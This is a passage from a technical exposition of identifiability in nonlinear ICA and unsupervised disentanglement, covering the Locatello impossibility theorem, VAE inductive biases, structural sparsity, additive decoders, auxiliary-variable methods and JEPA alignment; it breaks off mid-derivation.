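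The second pair of coordinates is as independent and as uniform as the joint angles. An engineer who knows that the sensors combine the joints linearly can reject this pair, since no linear map produces a ratio. The engineer can then use linear ICA to recover the joint angles. Without that knowledge, the readings are equally compatible with an arm whose "joints" are s²/2 and z₁/s.

The first coordinate can be any smooth function of the readings, not just a single sensor, provided another function completes it to an invertible map. The construction then supplies an independent second coordinate. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the "absurd" consequence that every observed variable could count as an independent component. Non-Gaussian sources help in the linear case but not here, because we can stretch each uniform coordinate separately into any continuous distribution,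 including the true source's. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the outputs are independent even when the sources are not. Finding independent coordinates is therefore no evidence that the world contains independent sources.

The linear argument fails for nonlinear mixing because independence supplies too few equations to determine the unknowns. Near any point, a smooth mixing function is approximately a matrix. For two sources, this matrix has four entries, or two if we ignore the scale of each source, and independence supplies one equation per point. In the linear case, the matrix is the same everywhere, so two suitable points give enough equations. When the mixing is nonlinear, each new point has its own matrix, which adds two unknowns but only one equation. This leaves one number undetermined at every point, much as if we could choose a new rotation angle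 at each place in the latent space.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

By the late 2010s many researchers were training deep networks to disentangle images without labels, and most of their methods encouraged independent coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, put the old difficulty in terms of this new goal. Their theorem concerns d > 1 latent variables z with distribution P and a density that factorises, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ), which means that the variables are independent. It asserts that there are infinitely many bijections f from the support of z (the set of values z can take) to itself with two properties:

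- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u.
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support.

The first property means that every new coordinate depends on every old one, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The second means that the new latent variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. The proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, gᵢ(u) = P(zᵢ ≤ uᵢ). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
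2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard Gaussian, hᵢ(v) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ), where ψ is the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, because a round cloud stays round.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. Each coordinate gets back its original distribution.

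The map is f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))). Only multiplication by A mixes coordinates, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by factors that are almost never zero. Infinitely many matrices A qualify, which gives infinitely many functions f.

One suitable matrix has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). In the arm example, let both angles be uniform between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, steps 1 and 2 give (0, 0), the matrix maps this point to itself, and f returns (0.5, 0.5). If only the shoulder then turns, to 0.84, the Gaussian values become about (1, 0), the matrix sends them to (0.8, −0.6), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.79, 0.27). Both new coordinates have changed, although the elbow did not move.

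Suppose the world makes images from z with mixing function g. A second world could make the same images, with the same probabilities, from ẑ = f(z) with mixing function g∘f⁻¹. If a method finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to z, that representation is entangled with respect to ẑ, so the method fails in the second world. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many observations.

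In *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Zhang and Chan (2008) had already listed this recipe among the ways to produce independent coordinates that are not the sources. Locatello and colleagues present their explicit, completely entangled alternative as the main novelty.

The problem is also worse than the theorem suggests when the latent variables are already Gaussian. Steps 1, 2 and 4 then only shift and rescale each coordinate, so with a fixed rotation in step 3, f is linear and a linear readout can still recover the latent variables. But step 3 can use any map that leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, including the spiral described earlier, which a linear readout can't undo. The spiral turns each point about the origin by π times its distance from the origin, so it sends (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5).

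The spiral leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged because it preserves area and distance from the origin, and the Gaussian's density depends only on that distance. In polar coordinates, the spiral sends (r, θ) to (r, θ + πr), which preserves area because it slides each thin ring of points around without stretching it. For two standard Gaussian latent variables, the best linear readout from the spiralled coordinates accounts for only about 1% of the variance of either one, whereas after a fixed rotation it would account for all of it. Both representations fit the data perfectly. Replacing A with the spiral in step 3 scrambles independent latent variables with other distributions in the same nonlinear way.

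### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice, all of them versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE adjust this penalty to limit how much information passes through the latent vector. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty for statistical dependence between latent coordinates, and the two forms of DIP-VAE push correlations between these coordinates towards zero.

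Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of these six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image collections with known factors. Four collections were existing benchmarks (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D), and three were variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. All models had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The team scored each model on six published measures of disentanglement, which compare the representation with the true factors.

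The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. Reordering a representation's coordinates or flipping their signs has essentially no effect on these scores, so runs with very different scores must have learned representations that differ by more than a signed permutation. Such runs would also have failed the two-run comparison that tests statistical identifiability.

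This would matter less if one could train 50 models and keep the best, but computing the scores requires the true factors, which a user of an unsupervised method doesn't have. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They then tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one labelled dataset and using them on another. With the same disentanglement measure on both, the transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. With a different measure, this fell to 54.9%. Even with the same dataset and measure, it was only 80.7%, because good settings could still produce a poor model with a new random seed.

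Stronger penalties made the coordinates of the random samples that the decoder receives less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and its coordinates generally became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it directly penalises correlations between the mean's coordinates.

The models were small and the images simple, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with further tuning. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The experiment is outdated as evidence about large networks trained today, but it still matters for model selection, because someone with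 many candidate representations and no labels still needs a reason to prefer one.

### Accidental biases

The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, because for any method that succeeds in one world, there is another world with identical observations in which it fails. A method may still succeed in the actual world. The theorem does not distinguish between the spiral and the plain joint angles, but a real training process may find one of them far more easily. Locatello and colleagues also make this point, and conclude that success requires inductive biases on both the model and the data. The learner must favour one of the solutions that fit the observations, and the data must come from a world in which that solution is the true one.

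Zhang and Chan propose choosing, among all solutions with independent coordinates, the one whose mixing function is closest to linear. If this rule always selected a single solution, every perfect training run would reach it, and the representation would be statistically identifiable. That solution would still match the true sources only if the world's mixing function were itself close to linear. Zhang and Chan argue that this is often so for natural signals, but the observations can't confirm it, since the rejected solutions fit them equally well.

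Rotating the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE) need not change the likelihood of the data. The standard Gaussian prior looks the same in every direction, so the decoder can undo any rotation of the encoder's output. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that a shortcut in the usual implementation breaks this symmetry. The encoder adds uncorrelated noise to the latent coordinates. Engineers probably chose this kind of noise to simplify the computation, but it unintentionally gives some orientations of the latent space a lower training loss than others.

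Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns latent coordinates (a, b) into the three outputs 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² in the two coordinates causes an expected squared error of 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². The VAE's penalty discourages small noise, which in effect gives the encoder a fixed amount of precision to divide between the coordinates. If we fix the product σ₁σ₂ at 1, the best division gives most of the precision to a, which affects the outputs more, and the error is about 24.5. If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, both coordinates affect the outputs about equally, so an uneven division helps little and the lowest possible error is about 52.4. The two versions would reconstruct the data equally well without noise, but training with noise favours the first.

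A further rotation of about 5 degrees lowers the error to about 23.2, so the original axes are not quite the best. At that angle, the two coordinates change the output in orthogonal (perpendicular) directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove a general version of this under a simplified objective, in which each latent coordinate either carries precise information or goes unused. At every optimum, small changes in different latent coordinates cause orthogonal changes in the output. For a linear decoder, the preferred axes are those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

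Rolínek and colleagues checked that the noise rule was responsible by letting the encoder add correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, this lowered the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder with no noise. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those whose decoders were closer to orthogonal also had better scores, so some of the variation between seeds seems to come from how well each run aligns its axes.

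This preference helps only if the true factors lie along the directions PCA would choose. They don't for the tilt sensors, because turning the shoulder changes both readings and turning the elbow changes only one, so the two effects are not orthogonal. If the joints vary equally, the PCA directions lie about 32 degrees from the joint axes, and a VAE that followed them would mix the shoulder with the elbow. Linear ICA uses the same readings to separate the joints. The preference also disappears when two factors have orthogonal effects of equal size, because the loss is then the same for every rotation.

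In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), the same three researchers, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, later tested how much the benchmarks had contributed to the success of VAEs. They slightly altered each image in standard datasets, keeping the factors intact but changing how the variance was distributed. The leading VAE methods no longer produced disentangled representations, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. In the original datasets, the directions of greatest variance had happened to line up with the factors people had chosen to vary.

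Accidental biases therefore explain how VAEs can disentangle without contradicting the theorem, but they give little reason to trust the result on new data. A high score on dSprites depends on the noise rule matching the images, and nobody can check this directly on unlabelled data. One response is to make the bias an explicit assumption about the world. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the true mixing function behaves locally like an orthogonal linear map and that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and derives from these conditions that each latent variable can be recovered. Other approaches keep the mixing function general and give the learner more than isolated observations, such as the pairs of similar poses that Klindt and colleagues used.

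## Restricting how hidden variables produce observations

If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, observations alone provably cannot determine the latent variables. Many real mixing functions are more constrained. For example, a microphone picks up only nearby people, and moving one object in a scene usually leaves the others in place. The map h from true to learned latent variables must satisfy g = ĝ∘h, where g is the true mixing function and ĝ is the learned decoder. If g and ĝ both belong to a small enough class, few maps satisfy this equation, so the restriction can identify the latent variables without labels or other extra data.

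### Which variables influence which observations

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) restricts which latent variables influence which observed variables. Its structural sparsity condition requires that, for every latent variable zₖ, there is a set of observed variables such that zₖ is the only latent variable that influences all of them.

Suppose three people stand at the corners of a large triangle, and a microphone halfway along each side picks up only the two nearest voices.

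| | Voice 1 | Voice 2 | Voice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone 1 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Microphone 2 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Microphone 3 | ✓ | | ✓ |

This table meets the condition because microphones 1 and 3 have only voice 1 in common, and the other two pairs single out voices 2 and 3. The next example adds a wrist to the robot arm and a tilt sensor to each of the arm's three segments.

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Wrist |
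|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | ✓ | | |
| Forearm | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Hand | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

This table fails the condition because the shoulder also influences the forearm and hand sensors that the elbow influences, so no set of sensors singles out the elbow. Both tables have six marks, so the arrangement of the marks matters as well as their number. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* notes that the condition is equivalent to an earlier "subset condition", which requires that the observations influenced by one latent variable are never a subset of those influenced by another.

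The theorem assumes independent latent variables, a smooth invertible mixing function and equal numbers of latent and observed variables. The learner must fit the data with a table that has no more marks than the true one. Given structural sparsity and one further assumption, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of a single latent variable. The idea is that blending latent variables usually adds marks. If a learner blends voices 1 and 2 into two new coordinates, each new coordinate typically influences all three microphones, so the table has eight marks instead of six.

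Minimising the number of marks does not exclude every false solution. Applied to the three microphones, the percentile construction described earlier gives independent coordinates y₁, y₂ and y₃. Microphone 1 depends only on y₁, microphone 2 on y₁ and y₂, and microphone 3 on all three. That makes six marks, the same as the true table, so a learner that only minimises the number of marks could return these coordinates, even though y₁ mixes two voices. The theorem excludes this solution only through a further assumption, which limits how the learned Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) can relate to the true one. Zheng and colleagues present this assumption as a guard against degenerate cases, but it is essential in this example.

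In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues penalised the size of the Jacobian's entries as a substitute for counting them. On synthetic data that met their conditions, the penalised networks recovered the sources better than an unpenalised baseline, and their accuracy held steady as the number of sources grew, while the baseline's fell. On images of triangles, the four learned coordinates visibly controlled rotation, width, height and grey level. However, the penalty applied to the unmixing function, while the marks counted in the theorem are for the mixing function. The two functions can differ a lot in how many zero entries they have. For example, if each microphone adds its two voices, the inverse has no zero entries.

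Zheng and colleagues also describe cases where sparsity fails. Microphones placed close together all pick up every speaker. The angle of a shadow depends on a huge number of parallel rays, so its table is dense even though the mechanism is simple. Adding sensors can help because, according to *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025), only some of the observed variables have to meet a condition of this kind, which is easier when there are more observed variables than latent ones. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies the subset condition to discrete latent variables and leaves only the order of the variables and the labels of their values undetermined.

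### Solids, fluids and mixing functions

Other researchers let every latent variable influence every observation but restrict the form of the mixing function.

| Mixing function | Assumption about the latent variables | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal (preserves angles locally) | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Each latent variable, up to order, sign, shift and a common scale |
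| Orthogonal effects | Independent | Only partial results without further conditions |
| Volume-preserving | Independent | Not the latent variables, even if their distribution is known |
| Sum of one image per object | Almost any distribution | Each object's group of latent variables, up to a smooth invertible map within the group |

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) proves the results in the first three rows. Near any point, a conformal map looks like a rotation or reflection combined with a change of scale. If g and ĝ are both conformal, so is h. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem limits h to shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform changes of scale and inversions through a sphere. Independence then excludes the inversions, and non-Gaussianity removes the remaining rotations, as it does in linear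 ICA. Many more maps are conformal in two dimensions, and the proof requires latent variables confined to bounded intervals.

Volume preservation is less strict than conformality and permits the spiral, which preserves area. Buchholz and colleagues prove that such false solutions exist for any sufficiently smooth distribution of the latent variables and that they form continuous families. They compare conformal maps to rigid solids, which can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to fluids, which can be stirred. Volume preservation also imposes fewer constraints. In three dimensions, it places one condition on the Jacobian's nine entries at each point, compared with five for conformality.

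Functions with orthogonal effects, which VAE training tends to favour, lie between these extremes because the sizes of the effects can vary freely. Buchholz and colleagues show that no gradual deformation can turn such a function into a false solution if the function stays fixed near the edges of the latent space. They also find isolated failures, for example when the distribution of the observations is the same in every direction.

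*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* goes further and replaces independence with the requirement that every combination of latent values can occur, once each variable has been suitably rescaled. For example, a ball on a square field can have any combination of left-right and up-down positions, but not any combination of distance and direction from the centre, because it can be further away in the corners than at the middle of a side. The requirement therefore favours left-right and up-down positions as the latent variables. Among 720 trained models, those with an orthogonality penalty recovered the latent variables much better than those without one, whether or not the variables were independent.

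This result assumes that the mixing function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and that interactions between latent variables satisfy a further technical condition. An arm that would hit its own base in some poses also fails the requirement that all combinations occur, because it cannot take those poses. Proofs in this area deserve careful checking, since *Some Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes* (Buchholz, 2023) gives a counterexample to an earlier identifiability result.

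### Building an image object by object

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, consider images that are sums of separate images, one for each object. Suppose two balls move up and down at heights z₁ and z₂, and the image is x = a(z₁) + b(z₂). A learner fits the images with another additive decoder, whose coordinates are ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Because the learned decoder is additive, the mixed derivative of x with respect to ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is zero. Writing ∂₁ and ∂₂ for derivatives with respect to the learned coordinates, the chain rule turns this into

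a′ ∂₁∂₂z₁ + a″ (∂₁z₁)(∂₂z₁) + b′ ∂₁∂₂z₂ + b″ (∂₁z₂)(∂₂z₂) = 0.

Here a′, a″, b′ and b″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero. In particular, (∂₁z₁)(∂₂z₁) = 0, so at each point the first ball's height depends on only one learned coordinate. The same holds for the second ball. If the possible pairs of heights form a connected set and each ball's height can be determined from its image, the matching between balls and coordinates is the same at every point.

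Lachapelle and colleagues call the requirement on these vectors sufficient nonlinearity. Linear mixing, usually the easy case, fails this requirement. When a and b are linear, a″ and b″ are zero, so the equation does not constrain the products. With two coordinates per ball, the general version needs ten linearly independent vectors, and an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 values to supply them.

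The proof does not assume that the hidden variables are independent. In one experiment, Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and non-additive decoders on images in which the two balls were never both in the upper half. Both types reconstructed the images accurately, but the additive decoders scored 91.5 out of 100 for matching the true heights, against 70.6 for the non-additive ones. The additive decoders could also generate correct images with both balls in the upper half. When the balls moved in two dimensions with dependent positions, the additive decoders scored 99.9 and the non-additive ones 78.1.

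In two dimensions, the method separates the balls but leaves the coordinates within each ball's position arbitrary, so the spiral could still be applied to each position. Occlusion is a more practical problem, because the image is no longer a sum when one ball hides part of another. The experiments with two-dimensional motion excluded such images.

Later work relaxes additivity. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, and expresses this through higher derivatives of the mixing function. Its network separated objects in synthetic images about as well as models designed for objects. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) sets out a family of such conditions. One allows two objects to affect overlapping sets of pixels, as with shadows and partial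 occlusion, provided neither set contains the other. This extends the microphone condition to groups of latent variables without requiring independence. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) requires neither independence nor sparsity, and looks for a solution whose Jacobian has the largest volume.

### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

A restriction can also apply to the learner. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) represent the latent variables as d bits, each −1 or 1, because computers store everything as bits. An unknown invertible function turns these bits into observations. Every function of the bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. For example, the larger of two bits is ½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂, which has degree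 2.

A network can compute a task directly from the observations, or first compute a representation and then apply a separate function for the task. The complexity of the second route is the degree of the representation plus the degree of the task function. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the least complex solution. For a single task, the direct route is never more complex, so nothing favours learning a representation. With many tasks, a shared representation adds its degree to the total only once and can simplify every task. Using the representation is certain to be less complex overall when it lowers the combined degree of the task functions by more than d², where d is the number of bits. For ten bits, this means more than 100 tasks that each become one degree simpler.

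Which representation gives the lowest polynomial degree depends on the tasks. Take two bits, z₁ and z₂, with values ±1, and the alternative encoding w₁ = z₁, w₂ = z₁z₂, which loses no information. The task 3z₁ + 2z₂ has degree 1 in the true bits, but in the alternative encoding it becomes 3w₁ + 2w₁w₂, which has degree 2. The alternative gives a lower degree for the task z₁z₂, which is simply w₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks are uniformly random, all invertible encodings give the same average degree. If simple functions of the true bits are even slightly more common, the representation with the lowest average degree consists, in the limit of many tasks, of the true bits up to order and sign.

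That is the smallest group on the ladder, but it applies to bits rather than whole variables. If eight bits store each of the two joint angles, the theorem recovers sixteen bits in an unknown order, without identifying which belong to the elbow. The tasks also determine which variables count as the true ones. If most tasks were simple in w₁ and w₂, the same theorem would recover those instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must have degree 1, though they conjecture that many settings don't need this requirement. When some tasks do have degree 1, the latent variables are close to being task outputs, and Li and colleagues warn that finding them in the activations is then unsurprising.

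The result depends on architecture because a network builds functions from its own components, and a function that is simple when written as products of bits may be complicated when built from those components. The theorem still holds if the components preserve degree, but otherwise the representation that is simplest in terms of the components can be a complicated transformation of the true bits.

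Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with continuous functions. Standard networks use ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and proportional to the input for positive ones. These networks can fit a quadratic or cubic curve within the training range but fail outside it. Replacing half the units with linear and squaring units greatly improved extrapolation. The same change to a transformer that predicted the paths of thrown and colliding objects roughly halved its error at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions had almost no training error. These small experiments support the claim about architecture, but they measure prediction accuracy, so they don't show that the network's internal variables match the true ones.

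### Assumptions about a generator nobody observes

These theorems require an assumption about how the world produces observations, and the observations can't confirm it. If an additive decoder fits a collection of photographs perfectly, the world may be additive in the learned variables, or different latent variables may have produced the same photographs through a non-additive mixing function. But if no additive decoder can reproduce the photographs, the assumption is false.

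One response is to make the assumption part of the definition of a concept, as *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* does with orthogonal influence. But then the recovered concepts may not be the ones people wanted. For example, the joint angles behind the tilt-sensor readings would not count as concepts.

Some assumed structure can be detected from the data. An anchor feature is an observed variable that depends on only one latent variable. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, both the anchor features and the number of latent variables can be identified from the correlations between observed variables. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) recovers the full table of which latent variables influence which observed variables, even when the latent variables are correlated.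 So a researcher need not know this table in advance, but must still assume that it has a suitable form.

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, argue instead that the assumption need only be nearly true. They study mixing functions close to a local isometry, which preserves small distances as well as angles. Θ measures how far the Jacobian and its inverse are from a rotation, averaged over the latent space. If the learner chooses the explanation of the data closest to an isometry, the map from true to learned variables is a rotation plus a shift, with an error of at most a constant times Θ. A theorem from the study of elastic materials rules out the gradual drift in the local rotation that one might otherwise expect across the latent space.

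If the latent variables are also independent and suitably non-Gaussian, linear ICA removes the rotation. The average correlation between true and recovered variables is then at least 1 − CΘ² when Θ, the departure from isometry, is small, so halving Θ quarters the bound on how far this correlation can fall below 1. However, the constant C may be large, and finding the most nearly isometric explanation is hard in practice.

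Other identifiability theorems have no such tolerance. Piecewise linear functions, for example, can approximate any continuous function, including the spiral. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data from two Gaussian latent variables with a piecewise linear version of a spiral. In theory, these latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map. But when they started a VAE at the correct solution, training moved it to a plain rotation of the data, because the two explanations fit almost equally well and the VAE is biased towards simple maps. Analytic functions raise a similar concern. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere, but a smooth function without this property can be almost identical to it. A theorem that requires analytic functions may therefore depend on a distinction that could not be detected from any data.

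Robustness weakens the assumption needed but doesn't make it testable, since Θ depends on the true mixing function. Buchholz and Schölkopf give a reason to expect Θ to be small. Certain random functions from a few latent variables to many observed ones become nearly isometric as the number of observed variables grows. However, the function from an arm's joint angles to a camera image is not random. Both joints swing the forearm, so their effects on the image overlap however many pixels the camera has. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) instead combines a sparse mixing function with an observed side variable that changes the distribution of the latent variables, so identifiability doesn't rely only on restricting the mixing function.

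## Using time, paired views and side information

A learner usually has more than isolated photographs of an arm. The data may also include the date of each photograph, the task the arm was doing, or the previous frame. If the latent variables vary with this extra information, many false solutions no longer fit the data, even without restricting the mixing function to a special form.

### Why a changing distribution exposes false coordinates

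Suppose a camera records the arm in two sessions. In session A, the joint angles are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In session B, the shoulder swings more widely, with variance 4. The arm and camera are the same, so one mixing function must account for both sessions. Session A alone cannot rule out the spiral, because the spiral leaves a round Gaussian cloud unchanged. But the cloud in session B is elongated, and the spiral bends it so that its two coordinates are no longer independent.

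Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the gain by counting constraints. Independence must hold within every session, so each new session adds equations while the unknown mixing function stays the same. Time order also adds constraints. If the joints move independently, the shoulder's present angle is independent of the elbow's angle at every earlier and later moment, and false coordinates would have to satisfy all these conditions too.

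Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka turned both ideas into training methods. Time-contrastive learning (2016) cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to guess which segment each observation came from. Segments differ because the latent variables' distribution changes, so features that identify the segment carry information about those variables. In the simplest models, the method recovers only the squares of these variables. Permutation-contrastive learning (2017) trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from randomly matched ones. It recovers each latent variable up to an increasing or decreasing function, provided the variables depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian.

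### The theorem for labelled conditions

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general result for latent variables that vary with an observed quantity u, such as a session number, a class label or a time index. They assume that the n latent variables are independent once u is given, with a density from a conditional exponential family:

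p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Here Qᵢ is a fixed function and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each latent variable has k fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, its sufficient statistics, and u affects its distribution only through their weights λᵢⱼ(u). For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z².

The mixing function can be any function that never gives two latent states the same image, apart from noise. The main condition is that u takes at least nk + 1 distinct values, u₀ to uₙₖ, for which the nk vectors λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀) form an invertible matrix. Under some further technical conditions, any two models that fit the data then satisfy

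T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c,

where T and T̂ list all the statistics of the true and learned latent variables, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

In the noise-free case, the linearity comes from comparing the density of the same image under different conditions. The density of an image x under condition u is p(z | u) multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches space near z. Neither this factor nor Qᵢ depends on u, so both cancel in the difference log p(x | uₗ) − log p(x | u₀). This difference is a constant plus a weighted sum of the statistics, with weights λ(uₗ) − λ(u₀). Two models that fit the data must give the same difference for every image. With nk such differences we get nk linear equations connecting T(z) to T̂(ẑ), and we can solve them because the matrix of these weights is invertible.

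For two joint angles with Gaussian distributions, the result depends on what changes between sessions.

| What changes between sessions | Sessions needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The means only | 3 | A linear map that can mix the joints |
| The variances only, each in its own way | 3 | The order of the joints and a separate function of each |
| Means and variances | 5 | The order of the joints and a separate function of each |
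| Both variances, always by the same factor | No number is enough | At least the spiral |

If only the means change, A cannot be reduced to a permutation, because we can rotate the angles and their means together without altering the data. In the last row, the sessions all differ, but every cloud is round, so the spiral preserves all of them. A researcher therefore needs sessions that affect the joints differently, and having many sessions does not guarantee this.

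Khemakhem and colleagues tested the idea with a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on u. They used a neural network to mix five artificial sources, whose distributions differed across 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The average correlation between true and recovered sources exceeded 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did much worse. They also built a dataset in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning classified these segments accurately without unmixing the sources, but their method still recovered them. They withdrew a claim about discrete observations in a corrigendum because its proof contained an error.

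Independence given u is a strong requirement, since an arm's joints usually move in coordination. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) drops it. In its model, the density of an observation x under condition y is proportional to exp(−f(x)·g(y)), where two neural networks compute the feature vectors f and g. If f has d features, d + 1 suitable conditions are enough to determine it up to a linear map. Requiring non-negative features, or adding the square of each feature to the model, reduces the ambiguity to the features' order, scale and shift.

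This gives only statistical identifiability. To reach the true latent variables, they assume that changes in y act on each variable separately, though the variables may depend on each other in any fixed way. The joints may then be coordinated, as long as their coordination doesn't change between sessions.

Both results also assume a record of which condition applies to each observation. Zheng, Feng and colleagues prove in *Provably Learning Task-Relevant World Representation* that the assignment of time steps to tasks can be identifiable without labels, even when tasks interleave. Within each step, a sparsity penalty then separates the latent variables that matter for the task from the rest, but this identifies them only as a group.

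### Aligning two views of the same scene

Many current vision models learn without labels from pairs of images, such as two frames of a video or two altered copies of a photograph. Training makes the representations of the two images similar. Klindt and colleagues analysed one such method, LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that compares representations with each other instead of reconstructing pixels.

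If z and z′ are the latent variables behind the two views, the theory makes three assumptions about the world:

1. Independence. The latent variables are independent, and each one changes independently of the others.
2. Stationarity. Both views have the same distribution of latent variables.
3. Additive noise. Each variable changes according to zᵢ′ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ is independent of zᵢ.

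The positive result also requires the N latent variables to be standard Gaussians that follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull towards the average. The linear pull is a further assumption. A Gaussian variable that flips its sign whenever it is small keeps the same distribution, and adding noise to it gives a world that meets all three assumptions but lies outside the proof. In continuous time with constant noise, however, a Gaussian distribution does force the pull to be linear.

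Training minimises the alignment loss L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) a standard Gaussian. Without the Gaussian constraint, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same representation. The constraint also gives every coordinate variance one, so L(h) equals 2N minus twice the sum of the coordinates' correlations between views. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the coordinates with the highest total correlation between views.

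### Why nonlinearity costs correlation

Take a single latent variable. The linear function z has correlation ρ between views. For the quadratic function z² − 1, the expected value in the other view is

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is ρ². The cubic function z³ − 3z has correlation ρ³, and so on. These functions are the Hermite polynomials, which play the same role for Gaussian variables as sine waves do for periodic signals. Any function with finite variance is a sum of them, and different degrees are uncorrelated both within a view and between views. With several latent variables, a product such as z₁z₂ counts as degree 2.

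Suppose a learned coordinate has a share w₁ of its variance in degree 1, w₂ in degree 2, and so on. Its correlation between views is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

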